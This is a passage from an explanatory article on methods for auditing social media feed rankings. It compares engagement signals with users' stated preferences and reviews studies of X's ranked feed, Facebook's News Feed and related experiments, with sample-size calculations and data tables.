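Donated data can be very detailed. For *SILC* (2026), a study of video delivery, 100 TikTok users donated viewing histories that showed which videos they saw, when they saw them and how long they watched. The average donor saw 332 videos a day. To measure a preference gap, researchers would have to ask donors about a sample of those videos. They would still need a baseline, because the histories contain only what TikTok chose to show.

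Mock feeds solve the baseline problem because the researchers choose the posts and so know everything that was available, which no outside auditor of a real feed does. Kim and colleagues gave participants one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react naturally. Participants then did the coin task described earlier with eight different posts of the same kinds. Someone had a gap if they engaged with low-quality news in the first task but gave that category one coin or none in the second. A minute with a visible timer isn't much like ordinary scrolling, though, and because the two tasks used different posts, some of the mismatch could come from the posts themselves.

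In a randomised experiment, chance decides which ranking each person gets. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) describes one that researchers ran with Meta, giving Facebook and Instagram users either the usual feed or a chronological one. This is the best way to test whether a ranking changes people's habits or moods, because the two groups should otherwise be alike. Such an experiment could also measure the preference gap if the researchers asked both groups the same question about their posts. But each person would rate only one feed, so it would need many more people than a paired audit.

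#### Test accounts have nothing to state

Researchers can create accounts, control how they behave and record what the platform shows them. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model operated each account according to a description of one of 14 invented people. The 80 accounts for each invented person all used the same description, but the researchers varied the age, gender or location that the platform could see. They could then calculate:

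effect of the profile = average outcome with profile A − average outcome with profile B, for the same description

An audit might measure the share of posts that are political. An audit of real people can't isolate the effect of age on that share, because a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old also behave differently, and the platform responds to their behavior too.

However, test accounts have no preferences. A researcher could ask the language model whether a retired farmer would like to see a post, but the answer would be a prediction about farmers. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) describes prompting models to judge what audiences would prefer and comparing the answers with records of clicks and watch time. It states that the study didn't ask any people.

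Findings from test accounts can also become outdated quickly. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), researchers spent about nine person-months repeating earlier TikTok studies and found that much had changed in three years. When they obtained TikTok's data on their accounts, they also found signs that the recommender might not have used some of the accounts' likes and follows. If so, a test in which likes seemed to have little effect might only have shown that TikTok didn't count those likes.

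#### Posts the ranking didn't choose

Ordinary records of clicks and watch time are biased because a video's past appeal affects whether, where and to whom the system shows it. Its watch rate therefore partly reflects the audience the system picked. Kuaishou reduced this bias by sometimes replacing one video in a user's list with one drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The results are public in the KuaiRand dataset.

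Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used KuaiRand to compare random insertions with ordinary recommendations, keeping the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos in both sets. On average, users watched 34% of a video when it was an ordinary recommendation and 13% when it was a random insertion, so the ranking was good at predicting what people would watch. They calculate that about 27% of the average difference across content categories arose because ordinary recommendations showed some videos more often than others. The other 73% came from the same videos doing better as ordinary recommendations, perhaps because they reached more suitable people or appeared at better times. Zhang and colleagues don't treat this split as proof of cause, and they had no record of where in the list each video appeared.

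This audit measures only engagement, because nobody asked these users what they wanted. A platform could ask users whether they wanted some of the randomly inserted posts. It would then learn about posts that its ranking leaves out, such as the lock-picking video in the earlier example. A comparison of paired feeds is likely to miss such posts. However, users would get some worse recommendations during the test.

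Zhang and colleagues tested whether adjusting for differences between users helped pick the ten content categories with the highest watch rates, and it seemed to help slightly. They then also guarded against the winner's curse by using half of the random insertions to pick the top ten and the other half to score those picks. The estimated benefit hardly changed, but its margin of error now just included zero.

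### How grouping changes the answer

Researchers can also build their own simulated platform to test auditing methods. Bouchaud's simulation used models trained on likes and retweets that volunteers had donated to predict how 6,363 French Twitter users would respond to real tweets. Each simulated user got two feeds for 15 days, one ordered by the predicted chance of a like or retweet and the other by time. The aim was to see how the ranked feed changed exposure to tweets by members of the French Parliament.

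Across all users, tweets by far-right members appeared about 70% more often in the engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one. When the researchers divided users by political leaning, they found that the ranking mostly favoured politicians each group already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist LREM party. An auditor who looked only at the overall figure might miss this pattern and conclude that the ranking favoured the far right.

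The result also depended on how exposure was counted. In the engagement-ranked feed, about 10% fewer far-left users saw at least one tweet from the far-left party LFI, but LFI tweets appeared 34% more often in total across far-left users' feeds. An auditor could truthfully report that the ranking reduced the party's reach or that it amplified the party's tweets.

Unrealistic test accounts also distorted the results. The median tweet in the chronological feed was 2.8 hours old when simulated users followed 10 to 100 accounts, but 47 minutes old when they followed a realistic number. The median age in the engagement-ranked feed changed much less, from 4.8 to 4.5 hours. An audit using test accounts that followed too few others would therefore have underestimated how much older the ranked tweets were.

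The simulation counted only likes and retweets as engagement and left out posts from outside a user's network, so its figures don't describe Twitter's actual ranking. But they show that an auditor can reverse a conclusion by grouping or counting the same data differently.

The same can happen with stated preferences. Suppose a ranking raises the average rating by 0.1 for 80% of users and lowers it by 0.6 for the other 20%. The overall difference is only −0.04, although one user in five has a much worse feed. The whole-feed choices in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* show a similar pattern. Among participants who had used a structured form to specify what they wanted, 33% preferred the new feed, 28% preferred the baseline and 37% had no preference, so the average is close to neutral even though most people had a preference.

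### Separating wishes, exposure and clicks

Auditors inside a company can see far more than outsiders, but they can still confuse what people want with what the system offers them and what they open. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app, covering 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The profiles included the news categories users said interested them.

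For 77% of the 698 users Park could check, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Much of this match would occur by chance, because many people choose the same popular categories and click on them too. When Park shuffled the profiles, so that each user's clicks were compared with a different person's interests, the figure was still 62%.

Recommendations and clicks were even less closely connected. Only 11.3% of the clicks that Park could compare were on articles in the user's recommendation list for that day, against 9.1% expected by chance. About 65% of all clicks came through headline sections. An auditor who used clicks on this app to judge its recommendations would therefore mostly be measuring something else. The records also don't show whether a recommended article appeared on the user's screen before the click, or at all.

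Park also found that comparing unequal numbers of recommendations and clicks can create a gap. Recommendations covered a wider range of categories than clicks did, but there were also far more of them, and someone who clicks on three articles can't cover more than three categories. Park corrected for this by repeatedly drawing as many recommendations for each user as that user had clicks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in variety was 0.29 across all users before the correction. Afterward, it was 0.03 for users with at least five clicks and close to zero for those with at least ten. Another measure still showed clicks concentrated in fewer categories, so the narrowing was partly real. A paired audit avoids this problem by taking the same number of posts from each feed.

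Asking users which broad categories interest them is also a cruder measure than asking them to rate posts. Someone who ticks "politics" may want election analysis but not gossip about ministers.

### Measures other than ratings

Asking users about every post is slow. *Compass* (2026) had users list what they wanted to see more of and what they wanted to avoid, then used a classifier to check each video they watched against those lists. This gives the share of videos, or of watch time, that matches a stated wish. The method can cover whole sessions instead of ten posts, but the classifier's mistakes become part of the measured gap.

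Other measures compare the order of two feeds. Rank-biased overlap looks at the top post in each feed, then the top two, then the top three and so on. At each depth it takes the share of posts that the two feeds have in common, and it averages these shares with more weight on the top of the feed:

overlap = (1 − p) × sum over depths d of [p^(d − 1) × share in common at depth d]

The number p, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall. Suppose two feeds contain the same four posts, p is 0.5, and the share in common stays at 1 below the fourth post. The overlap is 0.5 if the feeds differ only in the order of the top two posts, and 0.96 if they differ only in the order of the bottom two.

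Kim and colleagues used this measure to compare the feeds their participants built with a feed ranked by total engagement. They also generated random feeds from the same posts to see how much overlap would arise by chance. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement-ranked feed less than the random feeds did, which suggests that participants tended to place highly engaging posts lower or leave them out. The engagement-ranked feed was the same for everyone, so the result may not hold for a personalised feed.

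*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* used another measure of order, Kendall's tau. It is the share of post pairs that two feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical orders score 1 and reversed orders score −1. Feeds that participants had ranked by their chosen values had an average tau of 0.06 with Twitter's own order, which is almost no relationship. This is weaker evidence of a gap than it may seem, because two feeds can order the same posts quite differently and please the user equally, and neither tau nor rank-biased overlap measures which feed the user prefers.

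A third approach compares a feed with a profile of the user's values. The *Value Alignment* questionnaire had 57 items covering 19 values, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value. An auditor could correlate each user's questionnaire scores with the scores of the posts in their feed. A high correlation would mean that the feed mostly shows what that person cares about.

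A questionnaire about someone's values is only a rough guide to what they want in a feed. When participants could set the weight of all 19 values in their own feeds, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire scores was 0.39. If someone cares deeply about family tradition but comes to social media for jokes, an auditor who relied on the questionnaire alone would count those jokes as a failure of the ranking.

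### How many ratings are enough?

Ten ratings per feed can't settle anything. In the example with a raw difference of −0.2, the margin of error is about 0.7 in either direction. If every rating is independent, the number an audit needs for each feed is:

ratings per feed = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference in SD)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The 0.84 sets an 80% chance, called the audit's power, of detecting a real difference of the specified size. Milli and colleagues reported a difference in stated preference of 0.06 SD for all tweets, which takes about 4,360 ratings per feed to detect. The difference they reported for political tweets was 0.18 SD, which takes about 485.

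Ratings aren't independent in practice, because some people say "yes" to nearly everything and others to almost nothing. Suppose each person rates ten posts from a feed, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. If separate groups rate the two feeds, one group may happen to include more generous people, so the audit needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many ratings as it would if ratings were independent. If the same people rate both feeds, their generosity cancels out when the auditor subtracts one average from the other, and the audit needs only 0.8 times as many.

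| | To detect 0.06 SD | To detect 0.18 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating from a different person | 4,360 ratings per feed, 8,720 people | 485 ratings per feed, 970 people |
| Separate groups, ten ratings each | 12,210 ratings per feed, 2,442 people | 1,360 ratings per feed, 272 people |
| The same people rate ten posts from each feed | 3,490 ratings per feed, 349 people | 390 ratings per feed, 39 people |

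The bottom row is a best case because it assumes that the ranking suits everyone equally. If some people like the ranking and others don't, the difference varies from person to person, and the audit needs more people no matter how many posts each one rates.

The table also uses the SD of single ratings. Milli and colleagues' figures use the SD of participants' averages, which is about half as large, so an audit looking for the same raw differences would need roughly four times the numbers shown. Their study collected about 17,000 ratings of each feed across 1,730 responses, from only 806 people.

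The analysis also has to account for the grouping of ratings by person. An auditor who treated 17,000 ratings as 17,000 independent opinions could easily misjudge the margin of error. Milli and colleagues kept each person's two averages together. Their test in effect swaps the "ranked" and "chronological" labels at random for each person, many times, and checks how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one. Zhang and colleagues similarly resampled whole users, keeping everything each user had watched.

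Testing many outcomes also produces false alarms. Milli and colleagues tested 26 outcomes. With that many tests at the 5% significance level, an audit of two identical feeds would find about one difference by chance. They named their outcomes publicly before collecting data and corrected for the number of tests.

Results for one kind of post need an even larger sample, because not everyone sees that kind of post. About 30% of the feeds in the Twitter audit had no political tweets in the top ten, and the political comparison could include only people who had at least one in both of their feeds.

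## What have audits of X found?

The clearest evidence about the feed on X (Twitter until July 2023) comes from three studies that collected data between February 2023 and October 2024. Only Milli and colleagues, in their Twitter audit, asked people whether they wanted the posts in their feeds. On average, participants liked the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, but liked the ranked political posts less.

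### Better overall, worse on politics

In the audit by Milli and colleagues, participants overall rated ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher on average than posts in the other feed (p = 0.022). If participants liked both feeds equally, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The audit's supplement gives the answers as percentages.

| | All posts, chronological | All posts, ranked | Political posts, chronological | Political posts, ranked |
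|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| Not wanted | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Across all posts, the ranking gave people about one extra wanted post in every 45, and the share of unwanted posts hardly changed. Citing this audit as proof that people dislike their ranked feeds reverses its main result. Still, the gain over simply sorting posts by time is small for a system that predicts ten kinds of behaviour.

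Users rated political posts 0.18 SD lower on average in the ranked feed (p = 0.005), mostly because the share of unwanted posts was higher (22% versus 16%). Both feeds had similar numbers of political posts, so the ranking must have done better on non-political posts. Users still wanted more than half of the political posts in the ranked feed.

Participants also judged the mood of each post. Ranked posts expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 SD. Among political posts, 62% of the ranked ones expressed at least slight anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. Ranked posts also expressed more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24 SD. This hostility appeared in 44% of ranked political posts and 37% of chronological ones. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had the language model GPT-4 judge the same posts, so the finding doesn't depend only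 on readers' impressions.

The ranked posts also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own side. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because companies look for rankings that bring people back. But readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness.

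People may have disliked the ranked political posts because the posts were angrier, but the audit can't confirm this because the ranking also changed whose posts people saw. Right-leaning posts made up 8% of the political posts in left-leaning users' chronological feeds and 16% in their ranked feeds. To illustrate with invented rates, if these users didn't want 60% of right-leaning posts and 15% of other political posts, the change in the mix alone would raise the unwanted share from 18.6% to 22.2%, roughly half the rise that the audit found.

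The ranking may also have depended on more than engagement. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, wrote 1,387 of the posts in participants' ranked feeds, or about one in 12, compared with 151 in their chronological feeds. During the study, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied. If the report was right, part of the difference between the feeds came from a decision to promote Musk.

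### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. For each participant, they took the roughly twenty posts the person had rated, put the wanted ones first, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. In a second version, they broke ties by placing hostile posts lower.

| Average per participant | Chronological | Twitter's ranking | Ranked by stated preference | Same, but hostile posts lose ties |
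|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts hostile to the other political side, per 100 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Rating (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The high ratings in the last two columns aren't surprising, because the researchers used the same answers to choose and score the posts. The first two rows are more informative, and show that ranking by stated preference removed most of the hostility and anger that Twitter's ranking had added.

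However, it did so mainly by dropping posts from people's political opponents. A left-leaning reader who rejects right-leaning posts no longer sees the ones that attack the left, but still sees posts that attack the right. In Twitter's ranking, 34% of political posts attacked the reader's opponents, compared with 33% when the researchers ranked by stated preference. Ranking by stated preference also didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side compared with Twitter's ranking.

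The second version avoided much of this problem. It took half a point off each hostile post's score, which put the post below others with the same answer but never below one that the user wanted less. The share of political posts attacking the reader's opponents fell to 17%, and ratings stayed the same. Many posts tie because there are only three possible answers, so a platform could reduce hostility without showing people anything they want less. But deciding that hostile posts should lose ties requires a judgement about what is good for the user or for society, which the answers about single posts don't provide.

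Both feeds drew on the same small pool of posts, about half of which Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked. Milli and colleagues note that people might welcome civil posts from opponents, but the pool may have contained few of them. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might be able to reduce hostility without removing the other side's posts.

The participants were unusually Democratic as well as young. Democrats made up 56% of the sample, compared with 43% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. This could affect the political result in particular, because the ranking changed left-leaning and right-leaning users' feeds differently.

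The audit also captured each feed at a single moment, so it would miss slower effects, such as people learning to write angrier posts because those rank well.

### Do amplified posts match people's values?

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked whether X's ranking favours posts that express what its users care about in life. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party. They measured each person's values with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale of 19 values, which *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* also used.

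A browser extension saved each participant's ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow. A language model scored the posts for each of the 19 values. The researchers then estimated whether expressing each value made a post from a followed account more or less likely to reach the For You feed.

They compared these estimates with people's own values using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

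| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that the ranking amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts that users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

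People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their values, but the ranking tended to favour those accounts' less well-matched posts. The overall correlation for amplified posts was −0.150, weak but clearly below zero. Among Republicans it was close to zero, and slightly positive when Epstein and colleagues repeated the study. The finding that amplification runs against users' values is therefore solid only for Democrats. Participants of both parties overestimated how well the ranking matched their values.

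A user's feed as a whole can still match their values when the correlation for amplification is negative. Suppose someone who cares most about kindness follows accounts that publish 40 posts about kindness and 20 about tradition. If the ranking shows 10 of the posts about kindness and 8 of the posts about tradition, it favours tradition, because it picks 40% of the posts about tradition and only 25% of those about kindness, but the user still sees more posts about kindness. The comparison also leaves out posts from accounts that the user doesn't follow, which the For You feed includes.

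The ranking most favoured posts that expressed following rules, the security of society and tradition, and it held back posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature. This may explain some of the difference between the parties. The paper appears to compare everyone with a single set of amplification estimates, averaged over all users. If so, the party figures could reflect a general tilt toward tradition and security that suits Republicans better, even if X treats all users alike.

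This study gives weaker evidence of a preference gap than ratings of actual posts would, because values are only a rough guide to what people want in a feed.

### Do replies explain the mismatch?

Epstein and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes largely from replies. Their extension also recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to over 24 hours. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts Democrats replied to matched their values slightly less well than chance. Replies were only 6.8% of all interactions, but in the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

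In a rough calculation, 68 of every 1,000 interactions would be replies. If each reply counted 27 times and every other interaction counted once, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. The real formula uses predicted probabilities and gives other actions their own weights, but the calculation shows that a rare action can have a large influence.

The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. A Democrat sees a post they object to and writes an angry reply. The system then predicts that this user will reply to similar posts, and moves those posts up the feed because replies carry heavy weight in the ranking. The user then sees and replies to more of them.

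The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers could analyse only 961 interactions from 149 people, and 6.8% of 961 is about 65 replies. The design is also observational, meaning that the researchers recorded what happened without changing anything, so several other explanations could fit:

- People may reply to mismatched posts because their feeds already contain so many of them.
- A dramatic news story could attract replies and rank highly for separate reasons, and the study took place just before a presidential election.
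- Another signal, such as lingering on a post, might be responsible. The researchers analysed only likes, reposts and replies.
- X may simply have more right-wing posts for people to come across, a possibility that Epstein raised in an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

A direct test would lower the weight on replies for randomly chosen users and check whether their feeds then matched their values better. Epstein and colleagues also say the mechanism needs a causal test with far more data.

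Likes and reposts made up 93% of interactions in the study, and they mostly went to posts that matched users' values. Stanford's publicity for the paper, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, went further than the paper by reporting that people engage more readily with posts they object to than with posts they like. Its title also goes beyond the paper, because the researchers scored posts for values, not for outrage.

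### X says it has changed the ranking

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by saying that the ranking no longer favours replies as it once did. According to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026), Bier had left the role less than two weeks before the study came out but was staying on as an adviser, so he still had ties to the company.

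404 Media reported that Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke angry responses. Bier said that X had boosted the reply predictor 15-fold for posts by friends in the previous month, and that this had cut ragebait to about a tenth.

In the made-up bicycle example from the beginning, a friend's photograph scored 0.30 and a stranger's provocative claim scored 0.84, because the user was more likely to reply to the stranger. If replies to friends counted 15 times as much, the photograph's score would rise to 0.10 + 150 × 0.02 = 3.10, and it would rank first even though the user would be just as likely to argue with the stranger as before.

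Bier's response supports the researchers' explanation more than it contradicts it. Bier wrote that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of the same content, which is the loop that Epstein and colleagues had proposed but couldn't prove. However, the published comment doesn't define ragebait, include data on the tenfold fall, or address whether the feed now matches people's values or stated preferences.

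There is a little outside evidence that the feed changed. *Twitter Thoughts For You*, a blog post on LessWrong, describes a count of the first 300 items in one user's For You feed, made around the time Bier announced a boost for posts by mutuals (people who follow each other). The share of posts from accounts the user followed had risen from 27% to 37%. The count covers only one person's feed and doesn't show whether the posts were less provocative.

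X has also made larger changes. In the code that X (2026) published in May, a model adapted from the Grok-1 language model ranks everything in the For You feed. Platforms also often make smaller changes by adjusting their weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out. Twitter had already updated its published weights once by the time the article came out.

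Academic audits can't keep up with changes to the ranking. Epstein and colleagues' paper appeared almost two years after they collected their data, and Milli and colleagues' paper appeared just over two years after. A company can therefore answer almost any audit by saying that the ranking has since changed, and it will often be right. But a change in the ranking doesn't show that the gap between engagement signals and stated preferences has closed. Checking that would require asking users the same questions about the new feed.

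### What seven weeks on the ranked feed did

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active users in the United States through the survey company YouGov and asked which feed each person used. About 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

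In the table, positive numbers mean more engagement, more conservative attitudes, or lower wellbeing. All effects are in SD.

| Outcome | Moved from chronological to ranked | Moved from ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Attitudes on policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and feelings about the parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

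Only the first two effects in the middle column are statistically significant. People who moved to the ranked feed used X more. Their party loyalties didn't change, but they became somewhat more conservative on particular issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

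Moving people off the ranked feed had no matching effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they leave it. People who moved to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched, a 60% increase.

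Seven weeks on the ranked feed was enough to change users' chronological feeds too, so an audit that compares the two after years of use will miss part of the ranking's effect.

The follow data can't fully explain the asymmetry, though. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have reacted differently to the ranked one for reasons the researchers didn't measure. The effect on attitudes seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

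#### Persuasion is a different question

The experiment doesn't show whether people wanted the posts that changed their minds, because the researchers didn't ask. Posts can change someone's opinions, or fail to, whether or not that person wanted to see them. Many people would care about a political shift as a possible effect on society even if every user were happy with their feed.

Part of the experiment bears on the preference gap, because people who used the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, which is a kind of stated preference. Among them, 82% of those who moved to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Their reported use therefore favoured the feed they had opted out of. However, they may have chosen the chronological feed for a practical reason, such as keeping up with breaking news, and their wellbeing didn't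 measurably change.

The experiment does not show that X set out to promote conservative views. Walter Quattrociocchi, who runs a data science laboratory at Sapienza University in Rome, made this point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He argued that the ranking promoted highly engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in this setting, and that it could favour other politics elsewhere. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, which is consistent with his argument.

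### Where the studies agree

The three studies measured different things, so their results can differ without conflicting.

| | Milli and colleagues | Epstein and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | February 2023 | September and October 2024 | July to September 2023 |
| Participants | 806 | 715 | 4,965 |
| Design | Compared two feeds for each person | Compared two feeds for each person | Assigned people to a feed at random |
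| What people reported | Whether they wanted each post | What they value in life | Their political views and use of X |
| Main result for the ranked feed | Slightly preferred overall, but worse on politics | Favoured posts that matched Democrats' values less well | Increased use and made some opinions more conservative |

All three studies found some kind of political tilt. In the experiment, conservative posts made up 14.6% of chronological feeds and 17.1% of ranked ones, while liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. This fits with the Twitter audit, where left-leaning users saw extra right-leaning posts, and with the values study, which found a boost for tradition and security.

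The tilt also seems to predate Musk's ownership. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a reanalysis of Milli and colleagues' data, describes an earlier experiment that Twitter staff and academics ran on about two million users. They found that the ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it amplified posts for members of extreme groups.

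The ranked feeds also contained far fewer posts from news organisations. In the experiment, the share fell from 27% to 11%. In the Twitter audit, participants' chronological feeds contained 532 posts from the news agency Reuters and their ranked feeds only 14. Users may welcome some of this fall, because frequent posters crowd a feed sorted by time.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* compared X's ranked and chronological feeds by having 243 users spend a week on each, in random order. The ranked feed showed them less news, but the news was of higher quality and they engaged with it more. The study also found little evidence that the ranking amplified political content or hate speech. These results are a reason not to treat the ranked feed as worse in every way, but they don't contradict the Twitter audit's finding about anger, since a reliable news report can still come with an angry comment.

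The studies differ more on how people feel about their political opponents. Participants in the Twitter audit felt worse about their opponents right after reading ranked posts, but the seven-week experiment found no detectable effect of ranking on these feelings. The reaction may fade quickly, or it may come partly from the audit asking people how they felt about the other side after every political post.

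## What do studies beyond X show?

Most evidence comparing a ranked feed with what its users say they want comes from X. In one audit of Facebook, now several years old, people rated posts from their own feeds. For YouTube and TikTok, the closest evidence comes from tests of the controls that let users reject videos. The gap probably exists on these services too, but these studies don't show whether it is larger or smaller than on X.

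Meta's survey of Facebook Reels viewers also suggests a gap between engagement signals and stated preferences. Viewers agreed with fewer than half of the interests that the company's older rules had inferred. Researchers can also collect both kinds of data on TikTok. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) collected preference data from viewing sessions and paid participants an extra $15 to donate their histories, which covered between 170 and 450 days.

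### Friends' posts on Facebook

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) draws on Zoom interviews with 662 American Facebook users. Participants shared their screens while an interviewer noted the order of the first 60 posts in News Feed, Facebook's main feed. Participants then rated each post that came from a person rather than a company, from 1 for "can skip" to 7 for a post they definitely wanted to see. The interviewers also recorded each poster's apparent race. Participants didn't know the study was about race, and when the researchers asked 50 of them about its purpose, none guessed.

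Posts that people wanted more tended to rank higher. But among posts that people wanted equally, those by someone of their own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average, even though participants rated posts by their own group and by other groups about equally. When Agan and colleagues repeated the audit with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, the own-group advantage was 1.11 places.

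One place in 60 is a small advantage. For the preference gap, it matters more that people's ratings seemed to have little effect on the order. In the United States, posts by the user's own group from the least-wanted quarter ranked about as high as other groups' posts from the next quarter up, so moving up a quarter in stated preference corresponded to a rise of only about one place at that end of the scale. The true relationship between ratings and rank may be stronger, because the audit covered only posts that had already made the top 60. The audit also had no chronological baseline, so it can't show whether sorting by time would have served people better.

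#### How quick reactions could cause this

Agan and colleagues trace the bias to snap decisions. In their model, people engage more with posts they value more, but in a hurry they discount posts by people outside their group:

chance of engaging = logistic(value × (1 − b × g))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number g is 1 for a post from outside the group and 0 otherwise, and b is the size of the discount, which grows when people act quickly.

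Suppose someone puts a value of 2 on each of two posts, one by a friend from their own group and one by a friend from another group. They have an 88% chance of engaging with the first post. Their chance of engaging with the second is 73% if they are scrolling fast and b is 0.5, and 86% if they slow down and b falls to 0.1. A system that learns from the fast scrolling will rank the second post lower, even though the person values both equally.

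The system can also spread the bias, because it predicts how someone will respond to a post from how people responded to similar posts. A user without that bias may therefore get a feed shaped by other people's habits.

A laboratory experiment supports this explanation. Participants chose films recommended by strangers whose names suggested membership in the participant's own group or another one, and some participants had to choose in a rush. A ranking algorithm trained on the rushed choices placed recommendations from the participant's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, while training on unhurried choices reduced the gap to about one place. In a second experiment, the gap was 3.3 places with rushed choices and 1.9 with unhurried ones.

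The researchers also looked for the effect on Facebook itself by auditing People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users reported thinking more about adding a friend than about reacting to a post, and the audit found no detectable advantage for users' own group in the friend suggestions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how fast people decide, and because participants rated how familiar the suggested friends were, not whether they wanted to see them.

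#### Why did political opponents do better on X?

Facebook's ranking showed users fewer posts from outside their group. In the February 2023 audit, Twitter's ranking had roughly the opposite effect for politics, doubling the share of right-leaning posts among the political posts that left-leaning users saw.

Both patterns could come from ranking on quick reactions. Users choose their Facebook friends, but they may, without meaning to, scroll past holiday photos from a friend of another race slightly more often than other people's, and the system learns to show fewer of them. A political opponent on X is more likely to be a stranger whose opinion infuriates the user. If the user stops to argue, the system learns to show more posts like that.

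Some of the difference may also come from the studies' methods. Agan and colleagues compared posts that users wanted equally, while the Twitter audit compared a ranked feed with a chronological one. A study that used one method for both race and politics on the same service could separate these explanations.

If Facebook ranked posts by stated preference, users would probably see slightly more posts from friends of other races or religions. In the Twitter audit, however, ranking by users' answers removed posts from political opponents. Following people's stated wishes may therefore widen or narrow the range of people they hear from.

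### Why Kim's interviews can't show how common the gap is

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 people aged 18 to 24. All 20 had a preference gap, because the researchers had left out four others who showed none in the mock feed and coin tasks.

The paper's counts imply that about 38 people took the test for a gap and 34 of them had one. These figures can't be used to estimate how common the gap is, because the recruits came from a website for paid research participants and all used social media for news at least a few times a week. The test's requirement of at most one coin for low-quality news may also have been easy to meet. If the researchers applied that limit to each kind of post separately, someone who spread the ten coins almost evenly over the eight posts could have qualified.

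Overall, people gave clearly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but they didn't engage more with high-quality sources. A platform with only the engagement data could not have told that these users cared about quality.

### Do "not interested" buttons work?

A user who presses "Not interested" states a preference directly to the platform. Tests of these buttons show whether users can narrow the gap between what they engage with and what they say they want, but not how large that gap is.

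#### YouTube

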